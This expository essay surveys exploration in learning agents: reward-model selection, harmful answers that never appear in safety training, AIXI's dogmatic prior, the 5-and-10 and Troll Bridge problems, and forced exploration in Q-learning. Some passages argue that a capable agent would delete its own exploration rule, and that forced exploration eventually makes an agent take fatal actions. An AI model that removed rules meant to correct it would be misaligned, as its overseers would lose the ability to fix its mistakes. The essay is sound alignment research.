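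In tests on maths and chemistry questions, the advantage of Huang and colleagues' method over best-of-N depended on the reward model. With 8,192 answers to each school maths problem and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered a small model's accuracy by 5.6%, while their method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and their method by 12.4%, a difference within the margin of error. Best-of-N may do relatively well on such questions because every answer is either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-N comes close to the best possible result in that case.

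### Harmful answers that never come up in training

These results suggest a limit on safety training, though none of the studies tested this. If a model never gives a certain harmful answer during training, training can't penalise that answer directly. The answer's probability changes only through generalisation from answers the model did give. If a model would give the harmful answer once in 10 million samples, a million training samples have only about a 10% chance of including it. If that probability stays the same and people then use the model a billion times, it will give the answer about 100 times. The number could be much higher if users, or the model's own earlier actions, create situations where the answer is more likely.

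Generalisation may be enough to prevent this. In the key-and-hammer game, a model learned to use a tool on an obstacle without ever having tried that combination, and a model could similarly learn from a few examples to avoid a whole class of harmful actions. But the game had one simple rule for every obstacle. Training can also mainly affect tasks similar to its examples. When Clay and colleagues gave OLMo 3 random rewards on 100 maths prompts, its accuracy on a school maths test fell from 86% to about 32%, while its scores for general knowledge and following instructions fell by only two or three points. Safety training on ordinary conversations might carry over as poorly to agent tasks such as managing a company's servers.

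The absence of a behaviour in tests also does not show that training has removed it. In the maths experiment, the model trained to avoid the correct answer still earned more and more credit for the steps towards it. Similarly, a model trained not to complete a harmful task could still be able to carry out most of the steps.

Developers can try to get harmful answers into the training data, for example by writing prompts designed to provoke them. Training can then make those answers less likely if the reward model gives them low scores. If raters never saw anything similar, the reward model's score is another extrapolation and could be too high. A chi-squared penalty would limit how much more likely such an answer could become, but like other pessimistic methods, it would tend to preserve any harmful behaviour that the reference model already has and the reward model fails to penalise.

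## Proofs about ideal reasoners that never test their beliefs

Theorists have proved that an agent with unlimited computing power can still hold false beliefs about the actions it avoids, because no amount of computation can replace observing the results of those actions. A larger computing budget would help, however, when a language model never samples a particular answer simply because training stops too soon.

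### An agent that considers every computable world

The standard model of an ideal learner is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives each one a weight. The usual weights favour simple environments: if the shortest program for an environment is K bits long, its weight is 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves it. After every observation, AIXI multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that the environment gave to that observation, then rescales the weights. It picks the action a with the highest value of

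Σ w(ν) V(ν, a),

where w(ν) is the current weight of environment ν, and V(ν, a) is the discounted reward that AIXI would go on to collect in ν after taking a. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and V is rescaled to the same range. No real computer can run AIXI exactly.

AIXI does experiment, because the expected reward it maximizes includes the benefit of anything it might learn. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a theorem of Hutter's that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value while it follows that policy. The theorem does not cover actions that AIXI never takes.

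The starting weights, or prior, depend on the programming language used to measure the length of programs. The choice of language hardly matters for pure prediction. A predictor with this kind of prior makes only a limited number of mistakes when guessing the next digit of a computable sequence, and changing the language alters that limit only by a constant. Bad starting weights lose their influence because every guess gets checked. Leike and Hutter prove that an agent that chooses what to observe has no such guarantee.

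### The dogmatic prior

The proof starts with any computable policy π, even a bad one, and any ordinary prior over environments. It adds one more environment, a punishing world. As long as the agent follows π, the punishing world behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts. After the agent first departs from π, it gives a reward of 0 forever.

The new prior gives the punishing world a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/2. (The weights in this framework may add up to less than one.) The punishing world therefore starts with 1/(1 + ε) of the total weight. If ε is 0.1, the weights are 0.5 and 0.05, and the punishing world's share is 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91.

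Suppose the agent follows π for a million steps. At each step the punishing world and the ordinary prior give the same probability to what the agent observes, so Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same number. Their ratio stays at ten to one, so the agent's belief in punishment stays at 0.91.

Let v be the value that the ordinary prior gives to following π from now on. The agent compares its options as follows:

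| Hypothesis | Weight | Value of following π | Value of departing from π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing world | 0.91 | v | 0 |
| Ordinary prior | 0.09 | v | at most 1 |
| Combined | 1 | v | at most 0.09 |

If v is above 0.1, following π is the only optimal action. Suppose π earns 0.3 at every step and another action would earn 1 at every step forever. The agent values the other action at 0.09 or less, so it never takes it. A single reward above zero after a departure from π would reduce the weight of the punishing world from 0.91 to zero, but the agent doesn't run this test because it expects to earn more by following π.

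The tribe in the earlier example from Halpern and colleagues gave its belief about the sunrise a probability of one, so no evidence could have changed its mind. AIXI with a dogmatic prior keeps its mistaken belief even though it gives every computable environment some weight, updates correctly and takes the value of information into account.

Leike and Hutter describe some consequences. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted binary digit, the prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets one digit in three right, which is worse than guessing at random. When AIXI chooses repeatedly among several options, it can get stuck on any option whose expected reward is above zero. More generally, for any computable policy there is a prior with which AIXI gets almost exactly the same reward as that policy, whatever the real environment is.

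### How much depends on a strange prior

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such a prior is unnatural, but ruling it out in general is difficult. Requiring the programming language to express ordinary hypotheses as short programs would not exclude the dogmatic language, which needs at most four extra bits for each hypothesis when ε is 0.1. Translating in the other direction takes more bits, because the translation has to include the policy π. But a rule based on the length of that translation would need a reference language to measure it in, and choosing the reference language raises the same problem again.

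*Musings on Exploration*, a post on decision theory, gives more practical reasons not to worry much. A world where one harmless-looking action brings ruin needs an extra physical law for that action alone, and a simplicity prior penalises the bits needed to describe it. Evidence from elsewhere usually helps too, as when people learn from small tests in empty places that a nuclear war would be disastrous. A trap is a state from which the agent can never recover the reward it could have had. A false belief that an action leads to a trap lasts only if the agent can't learn the truth without taking the action. A commenter replies that some simple hypotheses might predict well until a critical moment and then mislead the agent, and earlier evidence would not expose them.

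AIXI also has a weakness that does not depend on a rigged prior. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) explains a result by Laurent Orseau. In one environment, a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5, while an exploratory action leads to a run of steps with no reward, and the agent loses more the later it explores. A Bayes-optimal agent eventually stops exploring there, whatever its prior. A second environment could be identical up to that point but give higher rewards for exploring afterwards. The agent would never find out, and its value would stay 0.5 below the optimal value forever. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

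Bayes-optimal agents do learn to act optimally if the environment has finitely many states, the agent can always get from any state to any other, and it plans further and further ahead as time passes. Each experiment then takes up a shrinking share of the future the agent cares about. If the planning horizon stays fixed, Leike notes, a dogmatic prior can still trap the agent even though every mistake is reversible. An agent that cares only about the next reward also predicts sequences well, because a threat of later punishment doesn't affect it.

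*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) finds the same weakness in agents that must learn about each other. If one wrong action can cause a permanent loss, a Bayes-optimal agent avoids the actions it thinks dangerous, and its experience never outweighs the bias in its prior. The paper instead uses Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random, with probability given by the hypothesis's current weight, and acts for a while as if it were true. With the dogmatic prior, such an agent would draw a hypothesis other than the punishing world about one time in eleven, so it would soon depart from π.

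### When an agent knows what it will do

AIXI is separate from the environment it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) considers agents that are part of their environment and can reason about their own programs. Such an agent may work out what it will do before it acts, which makes the alternatives hard to evaluate.

The usual way to evaluate an action A is to calculate the expected payoff given A, which involves dividing by the probability of A. If the agent is certain that it won't take A, that probability is zero and the expectation is undefined. If the probability is small but not zero, the division magnifies errors. With a probability of 0.001, an error of one cent before dividing becomes an error of $10.

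Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with the 5-and-10 problem. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should take the $10, but several reasonable-looking agent designs take the $5.

One design uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or disprove them. These can include statements about the agent's own program. The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market where many simple betting strategies, called traders, bet against each other. Traders that bet well grow richer, which gives them more influence over the prices.

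Suppose the agent faces the choice repeatedly. Each time, it looks up the market's expected payoff if it takes the $5 and if it takes the $10, then takes the bill with the higher expected payoff. These expectations come from conditional bets. A bet on what happens if the agent takes the $10 counts only if the agent takes it. Otherwise, the market cancels the bet and returns the stakes.

Suppose one trader starts with most of the money. It bets that taking the $5 will pay $5 and that taking the $10 will pay nothing, so the agent takes the $5. The first bet was accurate, and the market calls off the absurd second bet because the agent didn't take the $10. The trader loses nothing and makes the same bets in the next round. Other traders may have more accurate estimates, but they have too little money to move the price and can't win more on a bet that is always called off. The agent can therefore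 go on taking the $5 forever.

The argument shows that the definition of a logical inductor permits this, though it does not happen in every logical inductor. The rich trader has the same role as the punishing world in the dogmatic prior, a comparison that *Musings on Exploration* also makes. The hot stove effect requires at least one disappointing trial, whereas this agent need never have taken the $10.

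### A proof that rules out the better choice

Another design relies on proof alone. The agent knows its own program and the rules of the game, and it searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof of such a statement in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

Demski and Garrabrant show that, given enough time to search, this agent always takes the $5, even though the $10 pays more. The argument uses Löb's theorem. Under this theorem, if a standard system of logic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for a statement P, it can also prove P.

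Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent will eventually find the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it will take the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5.
3. The second half is true as well. In standard logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
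4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's own system of logic can carry out steps 1 to 3, so it can prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every step of the proof is valid, and P is true of this agent. The mistake is in the agent's design, which treats a logical "if" as a forecast of what taking the $10 would bring. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. They use "spurious counterfactual" for the general problem, in which a reasoner wrongly rates an action as bad and therefore never takes it. The false belief in the market survives because nothing tests it, but here the agent also makes its belief true by acting on it.

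One simple repair they consider is to have the agent look for the shortest proofs first. It then takes the $10 in this easy example, but if the rules of the game are more complicated, the spurious proof can be shorter than the genuine one. Making the agent uncertain about its own behaviour does not necessarily help either. Suppose it is nearly certain that it will go left, and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Its expectation for going right is then well defined, but it is an expectation about what would happen if the agent were damaged, so an agent that always goes left for that reason is making a mistake.

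A better design solves the basic problem without exploration. The agent considers possible payoffs from highest to lowest and takes the first action it can prove leads to the payoff it is considering. It can easily prove that taking the $10 pays $10. A spurious proof could make it take the $5 instead only by showing that taking the $5 also pays $10. If the agent found such a proof, it would take the $5 and get $5, which would contradict the proof. So if the logic is consistent, no such proof exists.

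This method needs a proof for each action it considers. Logical inductors are meant for problems where the agent cannot obtain proofs and has to generalise from experience. Assigning probability one to everything already proved should correct the market agent's choice in the simple 5-and-10 problem, where the agent can easily prove what each bill pays, but it does not help with payoffs the agent cannot prove.

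### Trying an action and choosing it

Exploration fixes the problem in the basic case for the agent that relies on the market. Suppose the agent takes any action whose market probability falls below ε, say 1%. Once the market puts the probability of taking the $5 above 99%, the agent takes the $10. The bets on the $10 are then settled, and the rich trader has to pay nearly $10 for every contract that it sold for almost nothing. After enough rounds, the trader runs out of money. The agent eventually takes the $10 in at least about 99% of rounds.

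The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise, as *Embedded Agency* explains, it could treat exploration rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them about ordinary rounds. A random action could also be disastrous in some settings. Even where every action is safe, the agent can draw the wrong conclusion from exploring, because an action may have different results when taken unpredictably than when taken habitually.

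Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the applicant's source code, and wants a guard who would not steal. A single random theft might go well, since the interviewer could not have predicted it and might see no point in punishing a one-off. But an applicant disposed to steal would not get the job, so an agent that learned about stealing only from its random thefts would overrate it.

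Suppose the 5-and-10 agent also receives a bonus for being predicted to take the $5:

payoff = amount taken + 100 × predicted probability of taking the $5.

The prediction comes from the agent's own market, which cannot foresee exploration. With ε at 1%, the possible payoffs in dollars are:

| Usual behaviour | Predicted probability of the $5 | Payoff for taking the $5 | Payoff for taking the $10 |
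|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the $5 | 99% | 104 | 109 |
| Takes the $10 | 1% | 6 | 11 |

In both rows, taking the $10 pays $5 more. An agent that usually takes the $5 will notice that it earns more in its rare experiments with the $10, and will switch. As it switches, the prediction changes and the bonus disappears. The agent settles in the bottom row, earning about $11 a round when it could have had $104. Its experiments measured the effect of changing the action while the prediction stayed the same, but a change of habit also changes the prediction.

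If the predictor could foresee each experiment, taking the $5 at random would pay $105 and taking the $10 at random would pay $10, so the agent would learn to take the $5. *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, a post proposing a formal test for agents of this kind, likewise says that exploration fails when predictors can't tell that the agent is exploring.

Philosophers would disagree about whether taking the $10 is a mistake. The case closely resembles Newcomb's problem, in which someone has predicted what you will do and has already filled a box or left it empty based on that prediction. Causal decision theorists would say that the prediction is already fixed when the agent chooses, so it should take the $10 and gain the extra $5. But an agent that could choose its habits in advance would do much better by adopting the habit of taking the $5.

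Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same limit. In 2021, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied agents that learn action values in environments where the reward can depend on the agent's policy. They proved that such an agent can converge to a policy only if every action it takes under that policy is optimal for an agent with that policy. Always taking the $5 doesn't meet this condition, because an agent with that policy would get more by taking the $10. More data would not help this kind of learner converge to the better policy.

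### Troll Bridge

The proof-based design that solves the 5-and-10 problem fails on a harder problem called Troll Bridge. Demski's post *Troll Bridge* credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets +10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying put. If it crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the first version, a bad reason means that the agent's system of logic is inconsistent, so it can prove anything.

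The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, and stays put if it can prove nothing. Suppose it can prove that crossing leads to −10, but crosses anyway. Its program would allow this only if it had also proved that crossing leads to something better. The logic would then contain a contradiction, so the troll would blow up the bridge and the payoff would be −10. Hence, if the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove without that assumption that crossing leads to −10, so it stays put.

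If the logic is consistent, as mathematicians generally believe, the troll would have let the agent cross. Refusing is understandable in an agent that acts only on proof, because no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Demski objects that the agent is certain the bridge would explode when it should be unsure.

A version with probabilities rules out that explanation. The agent compares expected payoffs and follows a safeguard called the chicken rule: if it gives an action a probability of zero, it immediately takes that action. Like exploration, the rule keeps the agent from being certain that it will avoid something. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. A similar proof still works, and the agent again becomes certain that crossing is bad. The size of the loss makes no difference. If the explosion lost the agent a millionth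 of a point and a safe crossing gained it ten points, it would still refuse to cross, though any ordinary weighing of risks would favour crossing.

Random exploration does not solve the problem if the troll treats it as another bad reason to cross. Demski reports, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent with a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting +10 each time, before it finds the argument above and never deliberately crosses again.

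One objection to Troll Bridge is that the agent is right to stay off the bridge if it knows that it would cross only if its logic were broken and that the troll punishes broken logic. Demski replies by comparing the agent to a chess player, who should work out what would follow from a move before deciding that only a fool would make it. Otherwise the player might avoid a good move only because it looks foolish, when it looks foolish only because the player avoids it.

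### A troll that punishes experiments

A simpler troll can mislead agents that do no logical reasoning. It blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses as an experiment and leaves it alone whenever the agent crosses by choice. Suppose two agents use epsilon-greedy exploration and value staying put at 0. One starts with an estimate of −1 for crossing, so it crosses only at random. It gets −10 every time, and its estimate falls towards −10. The other starts at +1, crosses by choice, gets +10 and becomes more confident. (Its rare random crossings also cost it 10, but they are too few to change its mind.)

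The first agent is wrong about what would happen if it chose to cross, and forced exploration strengthens its mistake. Unlike the untested beliefs in the earlier examples, this one is based on plenty of data. But all the data come from experiments, and in this environment the outcome of an experiment doesn't help predict the outcome of a choice.

Demski considers this a lesser problem than Troll Bridge, because an agent that starts with a good opinion of crossing does well here, whereas no starting opinion helps an agent that accepts the proof in Troll Bridge. *Musings on Exploration* calls this kind of test unfair. Someone can design a troll against almost any learning method that has a recognisable way of experimenting, and randomised experiments are one of the main ways to find out what causes what. The post suggests that no one should expect good performance where experiments are rigged.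 That seems right for the simple troll, but it doesn't explain why the agent in Troll Bridge becomes certain of an explosion when its record shows only safe crossings.

### Separating two kinds of expectation

Demski proposes a solution in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021). An agent's conditional expectation for an action is the payoff it would predict on learning that it takes the action. Its counterfactual expectation is the payoff it thinks taking the action would bring. Demski argues that the two should be equal, because otherwise someone could offer the agent a set of bets that is sure to lose it money.

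To avoid returning to Troll Bridge, where the conditional expectation goes wrong, Demski proposes that the two expectations should agree in practice without the agent calculating one from the other. Suppose both start at +10 for crossing. The argument against crossing begins by supposing that the agent has proved that crossing leads to −10. Under that supposition the conditional expectation has to fall to −10, but the counterfactual one can stay at +10. The agent would then cross because it expects a good result, which the troll allows. Assuming the proof exists no longer makes its conclusion true, so Löb's theorem does not apply, the agent never finds a proof that crossing is bad, and both expectations stay at +10.

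Demski says that he has not yet constructed an agent that works this way. It is hard to make the counterfactual expectations agree with the conditional ones through learning, because no one observes the results of the actions not taken. He illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem. A small box holds $1, and a big box holds $10 only if the predictor expects the agent to leave the small one. The agent takes only the big box and gets $10. If most of the money in its market belongs to traders who think that the boxes' contents don't depend on its choice, the market's estimate of what taking both would have paid is $11. Demski expects that estimate to last forever. Traders who bet on the correct figure of $1 would probably lose their money, because the market settles bets on the untaken action by prevailing opinion instead of calling them off.

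In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein argue that a decision theory for such agents needs a way to reason about logically impossible alternatives. They discuss two attempts, one based on causal diagrams and the other on proof search. Researchers still have not agreed on a method.

### Whether exploration is a hack

In the comments on *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, one reader calls exploration a hack. The reader argues that a good decision theory should need only the natural uncertainty of an agent that hasn't finished thinking and might still find a good argument for any option. Another replies that nearly all algorithms for choosing repeatedly between uncertain options rely on exploration, because they would otherwise keep underrating some options. According to a third response, exploring early in a repeated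 choice provides information for later, but exploring in a one-time choice is a hack that serves only to make the agent's expectations well defined. The post's author agrees with the criticism but is content to rely on exploration for now.

A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* disputes that exploration is useless in one-off choices. An agent with a logical inductor can calculate what simpler agents like itself would do in the same problem. Some of those simpler agents would explore, and the agent can learn from their results without taking the risk itself. In the standard design, though, the agent still explores forever.

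The post itself raises the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would remove its exploration rule. AIXI would not choose to add forced exploration to its usual policy, because its current beliefs imply that doing so would lower the policy's expected value. A commenter answers that an agent might keep the rule if it understood why it needed the rule. The dogmatic prior is a difficult case for that answer, because an agent with this prior assigns a probability of 0.91 to the hypothesis that it would get no reward after its first experiment. By its own calculation, it should therefore delete the rule that would correct its mistake.

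## What forced exploration guarantees and what it costs

Forced exploration would correct the mistake of the agent with the dogmatic prior, because it makes an agent try other actions regardless of what the agent expects from them. For the same reason, it makes an agent try actions that really are disastrous. Whether forced exploration makes an agent safer therefore depends mainly on whether the agent can recover from a bad action.

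### When Q-learning converges

Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning with a table finds the optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, state the conditions precisely. The numbers of states and actions must be finite. For each pair of state and action, let η₁, η₂, η₃ and so on be the learning rates at the first, second and third trial. These must satisfy

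η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … = ∞ and η₁² + η₂² + η₃² + … < ∞.

The estimates then converge to the optimal Q-values with probability 1.

The first condition makes the starting value fade. Each update mixes the old estimate with the target, so after n trials the starting value still has a weight of

(1 − η₁)(1 − η₂) … (1 − ηₙ).

With learning rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the starting value's weight in the estimate after n trials is 1/(n + 1), which shrinks to zero. With rates of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, a wrong starting value keeps at least half its influence however many trials follow. The second condition, that the squared learning rates have a finite sum, makes later updates small enough for random variation to average out. The first condition, that the rates themselves sum to infinity, can hold only if the agent tries the action infinitely often in that state.

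If every action has a fixed minimum probability, the agent will keep trying every action in any state it keeps visiting, but it may not keep visiting every state. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues therefore also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other (*Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, 2000).

The theorem puts no limit on how long learning takes, and it applies only to agents that store their values in a table. DQN, for example, uses a neural network, and it still overestimates values in Atari games even though it explores while learning. Forced exploration also isn't always needed in practice. Singh and colleagues note that a greedy learner had become the best backgammon program of its day. The dice may have helped, because they lead even a greedy player into many different positions.

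### A cap on importance weights

Forced exploration also makes an agent's records more useful for evaluating other policies. With m actions, an epsilon-greedy agent takes its preferred action with probability 1 − ε + ε/m and each of the others with probability ε/m. So b(a | s) is never below ε/m. Since π(a | s) is never above 1,

π(a | s) / b(a | s) ≤ m / ε.

Overlap then holds for every possible new policy. With ten actions and an ε of 0.1, no record's weight exceeds 100, and a record of the preferred action has a weight of at most 1/0.91, or about 1.1.

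The cap limits how much a single record can distort an estimate, but the estimate can still be imprecise. Suppose the new policy always picks one action that the old agent didn't prefer. Only one record in 100 counts, so a million records give an estimate about as precise as 10,000 records collected under the new policy would. For a sequence of H decisions, the cap is (m/ε)^H, which is ten billion for five decisions when m/ε is 100.

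The agent's records can also be free of hidden confounding, because the agent's choices depend only on its inputs and a random number. If the records include all those inputs, nothing unrecorded can influence both the action and the reward, and an analyst can calculate b exactly.

### Ten actions and an epsilon of 0.1

With these settings, the agent takes each non-preferred action 1% of the time. Suppose that one of them is fatal and available at every step. The probability that the agent takes it within n steps is

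1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 63% after 100 steps and 99.996% after 1,000. The agent's beliefs make no difference as long as it prefers something else. An agent that correctly gives the action an extremely low value takes it just as often as one that considers it slightly worse than the best. Garrabrant, in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, calls this the obvious problem with exploring at a fixed rate, since an agent may make a great many decisions. Reducing ε to 0.001 only postpones the result to about 100,000 steps.

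If a large reward requires five particular non-preferred actions in a row, the chance of producing that sequence at random is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion per attempt. At one action per second, an agent making one attempt after another would need about 1,600 years on average to complete the sequence, but it would almost certainly take the fatal action within the first 20 minutes.

Random exploration finds one-step disasters quickly, but it is very slow to find outcomes, good or bad, that take several unusual steps. The agent is much more likely to reach such an outcome if the first steps bring some reward of their own, because it then comes to prefer those steps and explores from there.

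### Letting epsilon shrink

A natural response is to explore less as the agent learns more. Singh and colleagues show that ε can shrink as c/n, where n is the number of visits to the state and c is a constant between 0 and 1. The agent still tries every action infinitely often, and its behaviour approaches the greedy policy.

The proof uses an extension of the Borel–Cantelli lemma. With probability 1, the agent takes an action infinitely often if the probabilities of taking it on each successive visit have an infinite sum, and only finitely many times if the sum is finite. For example, the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, while 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to about 1.64.

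The table shows the chance that an agent with ten actions has not yet taken a fatal, non-preferred action that is available at every step t:

| Steps | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1/t | ε = 1/t² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 47% | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0% | 24% | 84% |
| No limit | 0% | 0% | 84% |

If the agent explores at a rate of 1/t, it is certain to take the fatal action eventually, though perhaps not for an extremely long time. At 1/t², most agents never take it. The same figures apply to a harmless action that the agent underrates, so at 1/t², 84% of agents never try that action and their false belief about it lasts forever. A schedule that ignores what the action is can't guarantee that the agent keeps trying the good action without also guaranteeing that it takes the fatal one.

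Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, found a similar threshold for an agent that first has to discover which actions exist, like a mathematician who has not yet thought of the technique a proof needs. If the chances of discovery on successive attempts have a finite sum, no method can guarantee near-optimal behaviour, even when the agent knows that exactly one action is missing and what reward it would bring. For example, if the chance of success on attempt t is 1/(t + 1)², an agent that searched forever would still have a 50% chance of never finding the action.

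Singh and colleagues point out that shrinking ε also makes an agent slower to adapt if its environment changes, while an agent that explores at a constant rate never settles on the best actions.

### What random trials leave untested

After a random action, an epsilon-greedy agent usually returns to its normal policy, so it rarely tests a sustained change. A medicine that works only after weeks of daily use would look useless in single-day trials. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) explains that an agent that might be in any of a very wide range of environments has to explore for long stretches at a time. The paper's agent acts on each hypothesis it draws for a whole effective horizon, which is enough steps to cover nearly all of the discounted future. With a discount factor of 0.99, 95% of the weight falls within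 about 300 steps. An agent that picks each exploratory action independently would almost never keep up an unfamiliar policy for that long. It also wouldn't test how others react to its habits, as in the example of the security guard.

Random trials also provide little evidence about rare situations. Suppose the agent that runs the chemical plant makes one decision an hour and has ten options, including shutting down, which it never prefers. If the plant overheats for one hour each year, the agent would try a shutdown during overheating about once a century. It would also shut the plant down unnecessarily about 88 times a year.

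*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an extreme case in which a situation becomes exponentially rarer. If the situation arises only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and ε is 1/t at step t, an agent with ten actions will try a given non-preferred action in that situation an average of 0.1 times in total.

When harm is delayed, more trials may not help. At a discount factor of 0.99, a loss of 1,000 that arrives 500 steps after an action lowers the action's Q-value by only about 6.6. An immediate gain of 10 would outweigh it, even for an agent with perfectly accurate estimates. If the state leaves out whatever is building up, such as fluid in a patient's tissues, the agent will also tend to attribute the damage to the action it took just before the damage appeared. If an episode ends before the harm occurs, no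 number of trials will reveal it.

### Walking along a cliff

In a well-known grid task, exploration changes which values are correct. The agent has to walk from one corner to another, and the shortest route runs along the edge of a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. With an ε of 0.1, Q-learning learns to walk along the edge, while SARSA learns a longer route further away. Q-learning gets less reward during training because its random steps sometimes take it over the edge. With four possible moves, each step beside the cliff has a 2.5% chance of being a random step over it, so an agent that walks past ten squares of cliff has about a 22% chance of falling.

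Q-learning and SARSA learn different values because Q-learning calculates its targets as if the agent will make no more random moves, while SARSA takes such moves into account. If ε shrinks gradually to zero, both methods end up with the route along the edge.

Singh and colleagues give a smaller example with three states. Without exploration, going right from one of them is worth 75.8 and going left 74.9. If the agent explores half the time in the same environment, going left becomes better, at 58.8 compared with 58.6 for going right, because going right leads to a state where a random action can reduce the agent's reward.

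An agent's accident rate during training can therefore be a poor guide to its safety afterwards. The Q-learning agent falls while it explores, but once exploration stopped it would walk safely along the edge if nothing else pushed it off course. SARSA's route is safer during training, but its values near the edge are too low for an agent that no longer moves at random.

### Agents that must try everything

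More sophisticated agents don't explore by picking isolated actions at random. Cohen and colleagues proved a theorem that applies to any exploration method that meets a very general standard of success.

They allow any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including environments with traps. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let V*(h) be the highest discounted future reward that any policy could expect after a history h, and V(h) the reward that the agent's own policy can expect, both rescaled to the range from 0 to 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if in every such environment, with probability 1,

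V*(h) − V(h) → 0 as the history grows.

The standard compares the agent only with what is still possible, so in a trap where every action gives a reward of 0, any behaviour counts as optimal.

An event can be anything that a full history would reveal, such as the agent's destruction. It stays accessible if a recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which some fixed plan would cause the event within a fixed number of steps with at least some fixed probability p. Otherwise it becomes inaccessible. The theorem also needs what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption, which is that the agent's value in the real environment never approaches 1. A value near 1 would mean nearly maximal rewards from then on.

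Under these conditions, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1.

The proof first shows that the agent tries every computable plan infinitely often in every recognisable kind of situation that keeps recurring. Suppose it tried some plan only nine times. Now imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the tenth trial and gives the maximum reward forever after it. The agent has the same experience in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both and never makes the tenth trial. In the second environment, it repeatedly has the chance to achieve a value of 1, but by the No Heaven assumption its own value stays below 1 by some margin. It therefore fails to become optimal there, which contradicts the assumption that it becomes optimal in every computable environment.

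If the event stays accessible, the agent carries out the plan infinitely often. Each separate attempt succeeds with probability at least p, so the chance that n attempts all fail is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

The possible reward in the imagined environment keeps this agent trying everything, whereas the possible punishment in the dogmatic prior kept the earlier agent from ever trying something else. Leike and colleagues had noted informally that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it contains hidden treasure.

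The theorem, applied to destruction, implies that the agent is eventually destroyed or permanently loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation and compare it to the position of patients in mental hospitals, where even a pen can be dangerous. The word fits an agent that could no longer destroy itself by any means, since it could probably do very little. But the theorem also applies to narrower events, such as falling down a particular shaft. A fence would prevent that fall while barely limiting what else the agent could do.

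In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski points out that an agent with forced exploration would eventually press a button that destroys the world, if there were one. He prefers agents that experiment only when the information seems worth the risk. Such an agent would not press a button it believed was dangerous, even if the button was harmless, so Demski expects that any proof that these agents learn well will need some assumption that there are no traps.

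The theorem gives no estimate of how long destruction would take, and it doesn't apply to agents without the guarantee. A Bayesian agent such as AIXI may stop exploring, as in Orseau's example. In a similar example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a 50% belief that this time never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the first step and returning to the first action if it fails has an expected value of about 0.59, so the agent should explore. If it first tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0, its belief that the reward will never come rises to 99%. Another trial then has an expected value of less than 0.46, so the agent stops exploring. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, and one of them recalls wondering as a child whether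 he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but never testing it.

They also propose an agent, called Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor.

### Where mistakes can be undone

Forced exploration is worthwhile when a bad action loses only a little reward. In the earlier choice between a known action worth 0.5 and an unknown one worth 0.6, two-thirds of greedy agents permanently give up the better action, so greedy agents average 0.533 per step in the long run. An epsilon-greedy agent with an ε of 0.1 eventually ranks the two actions correctly, after which it takes the better one 95% of the time and averages 0.595 per step. If ε shrinks as 1/t, the agent's average reward approaches 0.6.

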